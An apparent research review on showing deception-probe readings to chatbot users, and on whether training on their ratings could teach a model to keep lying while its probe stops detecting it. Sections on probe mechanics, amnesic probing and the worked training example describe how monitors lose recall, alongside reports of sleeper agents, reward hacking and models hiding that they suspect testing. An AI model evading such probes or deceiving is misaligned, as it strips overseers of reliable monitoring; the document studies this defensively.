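# Showing probe readings to users: can their feedback train a model to escape its probes?

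## Probes, user feedback and the path between them

A probe is a small classifier that uses an AI language model's internal numbers to score some property of what the model is doing, such as deception. Researchers build probes because a false answer can look as confident as a true one, even when the numbers behind the two differ. At present, mostly researchers and developers see these scores, but a company could also show them to its chatbot's users and train its next model on those users' ratings. The ratings would then depend partly on the probe, so training could favour answers that score low for deception, whether or not they are honest, even though nobody had made the probe part of the training objective. No published study appears to have run this whole process with real users, so the evidence on whether it would happen comes from work on its separate parts.

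### What a probe computes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and uses the last layer to predict the next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They contain a lot of information, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people cannot understand the raw lists.

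A probe reduces such a list to one score, its reading. Most probes are linear, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the usual form:

score = g(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The constant b is added to that total, and for a yes-or-no property g converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. For example, with activations (1.2, 0.3, 2.0), weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1.5, the total is 1.6 and the score is 0.83. Real lists have thousands of entries. To train the probe, a developer collects answers labelled honest or deceptive, records the activations behind each one, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, leaving the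 language model unchanged.

Probes can work well with very little data. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The team wrote pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the average activations of the "no" dialogues from those of the "yes" dialogues to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. A randomly chosen prompt with the trigger outscored a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99 times in 100, even though the dialogues contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The team attributed this result to the wide separation between activations on prompts with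 and without the trigger. But researchers had planted this behaviour, and deception that arises by itself in training may produce a smaller separation.

A high reading shows that information about the property is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be responding to something that often accompanies the property. Barez and colleagues therefore accept probes for early detection and triage, but consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probing results.

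A technique called amnesic probing shows how a probe's reading can become constant without the model's behaviour changing. Researchers delete the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction, replacing h with h − (w · h / w · w) w. The product w · h is then zero for every answer, so every answer gets the same score, 0.18 in the example above. The model may still behave exactly as before, because it can hold the same information in other directions or reach the same result by another pathway.

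### Thresholds, recall and false alarms

A warning light is either on or off, so the developer has to pick a threshold score above which it comes on. At a given threshold, recall is the share of real cases that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and the probe's threshold yields a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The warning light comes on for 80 deceptive answers and 99 honest ones. More than half of the warnings are wrong because honest answers are so much more common than deceptive ones. A stricter threshold might cut recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.2%. About three in four warnings would then be right (60 of about 80), but the probe would miss 40 deceptive answers instead of 20.

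Recall is hard to measure in a live product because nobody knows the true number of bad cases. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a monitor at the AI company Anthropic that prompts the company's model, Claude, after each response to judge whether the conversation is potentially harmful. (A monitor is any system that watches a model for misbehaviour, whether it uses activations, written reasoning or outputs. This one is not a probe.) At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they leave out any harm that both systems missed.

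### What depends on reading activations

The obvious alternative to a probe is to read what the model writes, including its chain of thought (the reasoning text that many models produce before an answer), but this method is getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interpretability team has grown more worried about this as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. The team found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A September 2026 TechCrunch report, reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), relays a story that Astra makes limited use of "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model reason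 partly outside readable text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

So developers are turning to activations. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published a similar tool, in which one model describes activations in text and another tries to rebuild them from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Developers are starting to use probes for similar work. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports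 probes that detect in real time when a model cheats to earn its score.

A translation tool outputs sentences and a probe outputs a number, but both depend on activations continuing to track what the model does. If training weakened that link, it could damage either tool. The immediate loss to Anthropic would be limited, because these monitors are not its main defence, but it would grow with each generation of models that puts less of its reasoning in text.

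### From a rating to the next model

Preference training means training a model towards responses that people rate higher. In its common form, the developer first collects user feedback, which includes ratings, choices between two answers, continued use and any other behaviour the developer can record. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that predicts from a conversation how well people will rate a response. If the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1, a standard formula converts the gap into a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers add a KL penalty, which keeps the new model's outputs close to those of the model it started from. Some methods skip the reward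 model and train on the preferences directly. A developer can also use feedback without training, by giving two candidate models to different groups of users and keeping the one users like better.

All of these methods create optimization pressure: whatever raises the score becomes more common, including things the developer never thought about.

A chatbot might show a "possible deception" light beside each answer, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user asks it to repair a program, and it replies that it has fixed the fault and that all the tests pass, but it never ran them. The light comes on, and the user, who would otherwise have been pleased, presses thumbs-down. A second user makes the same request and gets the same falsehood in different words, but the light stays off and the user presses thumbs-up. A third user gets the truth, that the chatbot could not run the tests,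 and presses thumbs-down out of disappointment.

The only approved answer now in the developer's records is the lie that the probe missed. If the third user had valued candour, the honest answer would have scored as well as the undetected lie, and training would not have favoured either. The light leads users to rate detected deception lower, but it does not by itself lead them to prefer honesty to undetected deception.

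### Four links that must all hold

For a displayed probe, meaning one whose readings users can see, to lose its value in this way, four things have to be true together:

1. Users see the reading.
2. It changes what they rate or choose.
3. Those ratings or choices train the next model, or select it from several candidates.
4. The resulting change lowers the readings more than it lowers the misbehaviour.

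The chain can break at any point. Users may not notice a light that sits behind a menu. Those who do may learn to ignore it, which would be reasonable if it is wrong more than half the time, or they may rate an answer only on whether it solved their problem. A developer may use the ratings only for satisfaction statistics. But the light can affect training even if the developer doesn't record it. A reward model typically takes only the text of a conversation, and it can still learn which wordings and topics tended to draw a thumbs-down when the light was on.

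The training could make the model deceive less, which is presumably why a company would install the light. It could also lead to obfuscation, in which the misbehaviour continues but the monitor no longer detects it. In the earlier example, 10,000 answers included 100 deceptions and produced 179 warnings. If training halves the deceptions and leaves recall at 80%, the light comes on for 40 deceptive answers and about 100 honest ones. If training leaves all 100 deceptions in place but halves recall to 40%, those figures are the same. The company would see warnings fall from 179 to about 140 in both cases, but the monitor would miss 10 deceptions in the first case and 60 in the second.

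Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the display. A log of whether the chatbot really ran the tests would be enough. A held-out probe might also be enough, which the developer keeps out of displays, training and model selection and uses only to check the model. A probe is no longer held out once the developer starts using its readings to choose between models.

### Direct and indirect routes into training

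User ratings are a fairly indirect way for a probe to influence training. The most direct way is to let gradients pass through the probe. A gradient measures how a tiny change in each of the model's weights would change the training score. When the probe is part of that calculation, the gradient shows precisely how to adjust the weights to shift the activations and lower the reading, and the model's text need not change. Safety researchers disagree about whether developers should ever deliberately train on internal readings.

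A less direct method is to make the probe's score a term in the reward. The model writes several answers, each one loses points for a high reading, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm uses the reading only as a number and does not calculate how to change the activations, so it has to find answers with low readings by trial and error. While the weights stay fixed, the same text produces the same activations, so an answer with a lower reading has to be a different text. The text includes the chain of thought, so a model could get a lower reading by reaching the same false statement through different reasoning.

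The chatbot's light affects the reward less directly, because a rater sees the probe's score and it influences the reward only through the rater's judgement. The rater may overlook the light, distrust it or care more about something else, any of which weakens the pressure on the model to evade the probe. Under simple assumptions, the remaining pressure can be calculated. Choosing between whole models is a special case, because two models can write the same sentence with different activations. If users prefer the model whose light stays off, their choice can favour a change in activations even when the text stays the same.

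In the most indirect case, raters see only outputs that correlate with the reading. Suppose the company removes the light, but users dislike evasive phrasing, and evasive phrasing tends to raise the probe's score. Their ratings will push the readings down even though they have never heard of the probe. A related effect, feedback spillover, occurs when a penalty on a model's outputs also changes reasoning text that nobody graded. Ordinary preference training on a chatbot already creates some of this pressure, so the effect of displaying a probe should be compared with that background level, not with zero.

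This order ranks the routes by directness, but a less direct route could have a larger total effect. A penalty in the reward might act for a few thousand training steps, while user ratings of a popular chatbot accumulate for months and can feed into successive generations of models.

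## What theory predicts when ratings depend on a probe

In theory, training on users' ratings can make a chatbot deceive less and, at the same time, make its displayed probe miss most of the deception that remains. Some algebra shows where the pressure comes from, and a numerical example gives an idea of the size of each effect. Both start from a simple model of how users rate an answer:

rating = quality − b × reading + noise

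Quality is the rating users would give without the light, so a convincing lie can have high quality. The reading is the probe's score, or 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. The number b (unrelated to the constant in the probe's own formula) is the average number of points by which the light lowers a rating. If a third of users notice the light and believe it, and each takes off three points, b is 1. Noise covers everything else, such as the user's mood, and averages zero. It offers little protection in a popular product, because if the noise has a standard deviation of one point, averaging 10,000 ratings leaves an error of only about 0.01.

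### No gradient passes through the probe

Suppose the developer uses the ratings directly as the reward. For a given prompt, the model writes response y with probability P(y). The average rating is the sum of P(y) × rating(y) over all possible responses, and training adjusts the weights to raise it. The gradient of P(y) equals P(y) times the gradient of log P(y), so

gradient of average rating = average of [rating(y) × gradient of log P(y)]

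The average on the right is over responses that the model writes, so the developer can estimate it by sampling. This is the policy gradient, which most reinforcement learning for language models relies on. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that the reward must not depend explicitly on the model's weights for it to apply.

Now put the rating model into the formula. The noise drops out because it averages zero for every response, and two parts remain:

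average of [quality(y) × gradient of log P(y)] − b × average of [reading(y) × gradient of log P(y)]

The first part makes well-liked responses more common. The second part is −b times the gradient of the average reading, with each response's reading held fixed. It lowers the average by making high-reading responses rarer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says policy-gradient methods treat the world as an unknown source of samples that the algorithm cannot differentiate through. Here the world includes the user, the screen and the probe.

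Strictly speaking, a displayed probe violates the condition, because the reading comes from the model's own activations and these depend on the weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, a method for training models to grade text, give the full gradient for rewards that depend on the weights. It has an extra term, which for a displayed probe would be

− b × average of [gradient of reading(y)]

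This term is the direct route, in which gradients pass through the probe. Ordinary training on ratings leaves it out, so the update does not directly teach the model to write the same lie with different activations. Instead, the update favours different text, which could be the truth or a lie that the probe misses.

### Why activations can shift anyway

A model's words and activations depend on the same weights, so an update that changes the words will usually change the activations too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of spillover in a simplified model where every response has a fixed list of features. Training pushes each response up or down in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. That push carries over to every other response to the extent that the two share features. A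 real network has no fixed feature lists, but it uses shared weights for all its responses.

Nothing in the update steers this drift towards lower readings, so it could just as well raise them. But once some lies happen to produce low readings, the reward can favour those lies. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, describes this for a system with an anti-deception probe connected to its reward. No gradient creates a deceptive plan that avoids triggering the probe, but if such a plan occurs by chance, training will reinforce it. A plan that only sometimes avoids triggering the probe may also earn some reward, and training can then improve on it step by step.

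### Rewards, reward models and choices between models

How much of this matters depends on how the developer uses the ratings. When the ratings serve directly as the reward, each one reflects the activations of the model being trained. If drift has lowered the readings on some false answers, users see no light beside those answers and rate them well, which trains the model to give them more often.

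A reward model breaks this connection, because its only input is the text. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model, which here includes the light. They show that a model fitted to numerical scores by least squares learns the average score over the hidden context. Here that would be quality minus b times the reading that the wording predicts for the model users saw. A later model that writes the same text with different activations gets the same reward. The reward model therefore cannot reward lower readings directly, only wording that used to go with them. If hedged answers tended to turn the light on, for example, the chatbot would learn to hedge less, in honest answers as well as lies.

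Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on choices between two answers ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This depends on how many users prefer an answer, not on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose everyone gives an honest answer 1 point, while a flagged lie gets 2 points from the 60% of users who ignore the light and −1 from the 40% who heed it. The lie averages 0.8, so a model trained on scores would rank the honest answer higher, but the lie wins 60% of direct comparisons. If most users instead take off just enough points to prefer the honest answer, the lie can lose most direct comparisons and still have the higher average score.

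Choosing between finished models by their average ratings brings back the effect that the policy gradient leaves out, because each model's average depends on its own probe readings. This applies both to checkpoints (successive versions saved during training) and to variants in an A/B test.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed in a toy problem that selection among learners can lead them to exploit an incentive that they mostly don't exploit under gradient descent alone. Each learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for each was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them increased the error on that number but made the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent mostly didn't use this trick. When several learners were trained side by side and the worst 20% were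 periodically replaced with copies of the best 20%, they often did, even though the measure of error had not changed.

Selection puts only weak pressure on a model, though, because one choice among k variants supplies at most log2 k bits of information. That is one bit for an A/B test and three for a choice among eight checkpoints. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, use this kind of measure to limit how far selection can shift a quantity. They studied analysts who report their most striking result, but the same mathematics applies to choosing among models. If the average readings of k models vary at random with standard deviation σ, choosing among them lowers the expected reading by at most σ × √(2 ln k). With eight checkpoints and a σ of 0.01, the limit is about 0.02. A year of weekly A/B tests supplies at most 52 bits, while a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down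 ratings can supply up to a million.

A similar limit applies to choosing among answers. If a developer generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, according to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). For eight answers, the bound is about 1.2.

Limiting the number of bits of feedback does not always limit the damage. If one of two model variants uses a new architecture that the probe cannot read, a single bit is enough to select that variant.

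### A worked example

For training with a KL penalty, a formula gives the end result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the model with the best balance of reward and penalty follows the rule

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this exponential tilting and warns that it can amplify errors in the reward.

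Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's answers are honest, 8% are deceptive and flagged by the probe, and 2% are deceptive and unflagged. These frequencies are invented. The rewards come from Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), in which they trained models on preferences shaped by a lie detector. They note that giving human raters a probe-based deception alarm amounts to the same setup. An honest answer earns 1, a flagged lie earns −1 and an unflagged lie earns 2. In the rating model, a lie therefore has a quality of 2 and b is 3. Without the light, both kinds of lie earn 2.

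With β = 1, honest answers get a weight of 0.90 × 2.718 = 2.446, flagged lies get 0.08 × 0.368 = 0.029, and unflagged lies get 0.02 × 7.389 = 0.148. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the new frequencies.

| | Before training | Trained with the light | Trained without the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 93.2% | 76.8% |
| Deceptive, flagged | 8% | 1.1% | 18.6% |
| Deceptive, unflagged | 2% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
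| All deception | 10% | 6.8% | 23.2% |
| Probe's recall | 80% | 17% | 80% |

The light prevents a lot of deception. Without it, users reward every lie, and deception more than doubles. But unflagged deception ends up higher with the light (5.6% of answers) than without it (4.6%), and the probe loses most of its recall. A developer who still assumed a recall of 80% would see 112 flagged lies in 10,000 answers and estimate 140 in total, when the true number would be 675.

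In this example, about 5.7% of unflagged answers are lies after training, with or without the light, compared with 2.2% before. Users' preference for undetected lies causes the whole increase. Unflagged lies make up a larger share of all answers with the light only because it makes flagged lies rarer, and other answers, both honest and dishonest, take their place. Whatever the probe's recall, the light cannot reduce unflagged deception in this model as long as it lowers the reward for flagged lies and does not change the rewards for other answers.

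Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much harm flagged lies do. The light is clearly better if they do as much harm as unflagged ones, but it may not be if the company has a hidden monitor that catches them and prevents most of the harm. With these numbers, the light does more good than harm as long as a flagged lie does more than about 6% as much damage as an unflagged one. A monitor would therefore have to prevent about 94% of the damage from flagged lies to make the light a bad idea. It would also have to do so without affecting ratings, which would be difficult because users notice when an answer disappears.

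The example leaves out false alarms. If the light also came on for 1% of honest answers, training would make the honest answers that trigger it rarer too. The share of warnings that are correct would rise from 90% to 96% while recall collapsed, so users would have good reason to think the light had improved.

### Better probes and stronger penalties

A better probe helps a great deal. The next table varies only the probe's initial recall, keeping β at 1 and the initial deception at 10%. Without the light, total deception is 23.2% in every row.

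| Initial recall | Deception with the light | Unflagged deception with the light | Unflagged deception without it | Final recall with the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.7% | 13.0% | 11.6% | 5% |
| 80% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 17% |
| 95% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 49% |
| 99% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 83% |

When the probe's initial recall is below about 67%, deception rises above its starting level even with the light. Above that threshold, deception falls, but the probe's recall still drops in every row. A probe that misses one lie in 20 before training misses about half of all lies afterwards.

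The KL penalty matters at least as much. Here the initial recall is 80% again.

| β | Deception with the light | Deception without it | Unflagged deception with the light | Unflagged deception without it | Final recall with the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5% | 15.5% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 47% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 23.2% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 14.2% | 45.1% | 14.1% | 9.0% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 54.8% | 85.8% | 54.8% | 17.2% | under 0.01% |

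With a strong penalty, the light does little harm and still prevents more than half of the deception. With a weak penalty, the model learns to give the highest-rated answers, which are lies the probe doesn't flag. As the penalty approaches zero, the model lies all the time with or without the light, and the only difference is that the probe still catches 80% of the lies without the light.

The rows also apply to repeated training. If each new model starts from the last one, and the penalty keeps it close to that model rather than the original, two rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.5. Deception would fall from 10% to 6.8% after the first round, so a company that judged the display by that round would consider it a success. Deception would then rise to 14.2% after the second round and 31% after the third.

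These figures all describe where training ends up if it runs long enough, but the early stages can look different. In the simplified setting of Shang and colleagues, the push on each kind of answer is its probability times its advantage. The average reward in the example starts at 0.86, so the push is 0.126 for honest answers, −0.149 for flagged lies and only 0.023 for unflagged lies, because they are so rare. At first, honest answers become more common and unflagged lies become slightly rarer. Shang and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, a common response with a mediocre reward can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. In this example, that response is the honest answer. They also show that errors in the reward for a response make little difference if the response is rare enough, but the threshold for "rare enough" shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

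Shared features could help as well. If flagged and unflagged lies have a feature overlap of 0.5 (where 1 would mean identical) and neither overlaps with honest answers, the push against flagged lies carries over to unflagged ones as −0.074, more than cancelling their own push of +0.023. The model would then learn to lie less in general. This is the main reason for optimism that the tables leave out, and it depends on whether the two kinds of lie resemble each other inside the model. A probe that detects something essential to lying may miss only unusual lies, which would overlap less with the flagged ones.

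### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Here, the regularity is that four lies in five turn on the light. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, which Manheim and Garrabrant had set out a year earlier, and each could affect a displayed probe. In the regressional form, which is the only form in the worked example, the measure is imperfect, so selecting for low readings also selects for lies that happen to have them. In the extremal form, training pushes answers outside the range where the measure worked, for instance into a style absent from the probe's training data.

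*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal form with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. A reward model trained on ratings from users who saw a warning light could likewise learn to reward any phrasing that tended to appear with low readings. In the adversarial form, the model deliberately manipulates the measure. The policy gradient does not require deliberate manipulation, and the tables do not include it.

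The harm depends on the size of the largest rating errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so the best-rated answers tend to be worse. In the worked example, the light corrects the ratings of detected lies but leaves the largest error in place, so the top-rated answers are all undetected lies.

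*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs only when optimizing an imperfect reward lowers the expected true reward. Suppose an honest answer is truly worth 1 and any lie −1, so that the average true reward starts at 0.80. One round of training without the light lowers it to 0.54, which counts as reward hacking. One round with the light instead raises it to 0.86, and a second lowers it to 0.72. The first round with the light therefore doesn't count as reward hacking, but the probe loses most of its recall in that round, so a developer would have to track recall separately.

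### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. A displayed reading does this with a delay. It predicts that an answer is deceptive, users react to it, and the next model, trained on their feedback, deceives in different ways. The obvious response is to retrain the probe for each new model. A probe is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

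Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses when retraining reaches such a point. In the simplest version,

outcome = a × stable signal + c × prediction

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the prediction, and c is the strength of the feedback. Each round of retraining sets the new prediction to the last outcome. If the developer adds a penalty d on large predictions, the new prediction is the last outcome divided by 1 + d. The predictions settle if c is between −(1 + d) and 1 + d.

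For a displayed probe, the outcome could be how deceptive a certain type of answer is, such as claims to have run tests, on a scale where negative values mean less deceptive than usual. The developer checks the answers against logs. A high reading now leads to less deception of this type later, so c is negative. If the stable part and the first reading are both 1 and c = −0.5, the next readings are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.63, and they settle at 0.67. With c = −1.5, the next readings are −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, and the swings keep growing. Each new probe is then badly wrong about the next model, even though it was correct about the last one. A penalty of d = 1 makes the readings settle again, at 0.29.

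The sign of c changes if the developer trains the new probe using thumbs-downs as labels for deception. Users press thumbs-down partly because the light is on, so the new probe learns to repeat the old one's warnings. With no penalty, the readings settle at 2, twice the stable part, when c = 0.5, and never settle when c = 1.

Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure c. In the first example, the reading changes by −0.5 and then by +0.25, so c is the ratio of the second change to the first, −0.5. With a penalty, the developer multiplies this ratio by 1 + d to get c. The method fails if the strength of the feedback changes between rounds, for example because users gradually stop paying attention to the light.

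## How users respond to internal signals they can see

The calculations so far assume that users notice a reading and rate the answer beside it lower. Since 2024, researchers have tested parts of that assumption in experiments on trust, beliefs about the chatbot and willingness to follow its advice, but apparently nobody has measured how displaying a probe reading changes people's ratings of individual answers.

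### The first dashboards

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, proposed that chatbots should have dashboards. These would display the network's model of the user, such as their apparent age, and its model of itself, such as whether it is writing fiction or whether features related to deception are active. They called the argument tentative and untested, and warned that users would not welcome some useful information. For example, a coding assistant's estimate of a developer's skill might reassure one person and insult another. They also wanted a prominent warning for when the system judges the user negatively. In a product that trains on ratings, users who saw that warning would have an obvious reason to press thumbs-down, even if the judgement was fair.

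Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a dashboard for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Linear probes estimated the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. A panel beside the chat showed each estimate with a confidence percentage and updated it during the conversation. In one version, users could also override an estimate, which changed the activations and produced a new answer.

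Nineteen people took part, most with a science or technology background. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a plain chatbot for one task, a read-only dashboard for another and a dashboard with controls for the third. After six turns of conversation, the probes' predictions of users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, compared with 94–98% on synthetic test conversations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason to test a probe on real users before displaying its readings. Over all turns, the predictions were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

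Ten participants said their trust depended on whether the chatbot's guesses about them were correct. The controls also gave people reasons to trust it less. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his status to "low" and got an eight-day trip. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses. Seven worried about privacy, and five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them. Participants still wanted to see the readings in future (6.1 on a seven-point scale), and were more willing to use the dashboard again than the plain chatbot.

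Participants in the dashboard study could check its readings of their age and gender because they knew both. Users can't check a deception reading this way, so they may have to trust it without evidence or ignore it. Even a wrong reading could help explain the chatbot's responses. The dashboard identified one man as a woman, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him.

Chen and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the chatbot's information and would use the chatbot again, but did not ask them to rate individual answers. Participants answered only after using the plain chatbot and after using the dashboard with controls, so the scores can't separate the effect of seeing a reading from the effect of being able to change it.

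### Readings of the chatbot's own traits

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) showed users readings about the chatbot rather than about themselves. They asked 80 people, recruited online, to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a circular chart predicting its traits, including how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) it would be. The predictions came from the model's activations at the end of the instructions, so they did not describe any particular answer.

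Participants rated the chart 6.0 out of 7 for helpfulness, but it had no measurable effect on what they did. Both groups sent about the same number of messages (8.2 with the chart and 9.1 without), revised their instructions equally often and ended up with similar chatbots. People with the chart reported more trust at the end (5.6 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale), but this result is fragile. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and the increase in trust over the session did not differ between the groups.

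Like Chen and colleagues, the team did not collect ratings of answers. The closest measure was whether people felt they had got the character they wanted, and the chart made no significant difference to this. But with about 40 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, and a much smaller effect could still matter in a product with millions of ratings.

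Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested live readings on 246 people. One group saw no readings, another saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and a third saw a chart that updated after every message and pointed out the largest change. After ten minutes of conversation, everyone rated the chatbot on six traits, including honesty and empathy. People who saw either chart gave ratings about 0.36 standard deviations closer to the model's average readings than people who saw no readings, and the live chart helped more than the fixed one.

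The team interprets this as users understanding the model better. But it measured accuracy against the readings, so the result would look much the same if users had believed a faulty chart. Either way, the readings changed users' opinions of the chatbot, which is part of the second link.

One participant looked at the live chart but chose to ignore it and judge honesty and toxicity from the text. They gave the chatbot the top score for empathy, although its empathy reading was negative on every turn. The team treats this as a large error, but the replies read as supportive, and a user who wanted support could reasonably have given them a thumbs-up.

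The effect on trust differed from that in the earlier experiment. Trust rose slightly, but only among people who saw no readings. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. In the earlier one, for instance, people judged a chatbot they had designed themselves.

The instructions in the second experiment also told all participants to watch how the chatbot's personality changed, so they probably paid more attention to the charts than ordinary users would. Public tools for viewing activations mostly serve specialists. Karny and colleagues mention Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for researchers with a demo that tracks how far a chatbot moves from its usual assistant persona. *PatchLens* (2026) presents a tool meant to open such techniques to non-experts and reviews the evidence on how users read interpretability output. According to that review, almost everything known comes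 from other methods, such as highlighting the parts of an input that influenced a prediction. Users systematically misread those highlights as causes, even where the model did not rely on the highlighted parts.

### Warnings and confidence labels

The clearest evidence that a warning can lower people's opinion of an answer comes from an experiment without probe readings. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful objective. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics as they occurred, highlighted the wording and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the warnings. They also considered the advice more biased and less actionable, and the chatbot less ethical and less reliable.

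People who think advice is biased and hard to act on would probably rate it lower, so this result supports the second link fairly well. A bare warning light would probably have a weaker effect, since it gives no explanation. Also, the chatbot in this experiment was manipulative in every conversation, whereas a real product would have false alarms.

The design of the display matters for the first link. In a pilot with 12 people, Smith and colleagues found that participants read short tags beneath the messages but rarely used a detailed side panel, which they found overwhelming. The team dropped the panel and kept the tags. The pilot chatbot was also so openly manipulative that many of the warnings were redundant, so the team made it subtler for the main experiment. A deception light would likewise affect ratings most for lies that users wouldn't notice by themselves.

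Confidence labels have weaker effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some with a confidence label, a percentage or information about sources. These indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

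A user who runs a repaired program and sees it crash doesn't need a deception probe's reading to know the repair failed. The reading would mostly affect how users rate claims they can't check or haven't checked yet. Those are also the claims where a lie the probe misses is most likely to get a thumbs-up.

People also disagree about what a confidence reading means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues heard it described as the probability that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is right, and the share based on the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Interviewees could accept low confidence beside a correct answer, but high confidence beside a wrong one angered them, and one said it would probably make them stop using AI. A "no deception detected" light beside a lie could provoke the same reaction,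 but only if the user discovers the lie.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but not their decisions more accurate, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Users of a deception light would have the same difficulty with unflagged answers, which would include both honest answers and undetected lies. Flags can also lead people to reject correct answers. In an experiment cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting uncertain passages had this effect, although it also made people less likely to rely on AI too much.

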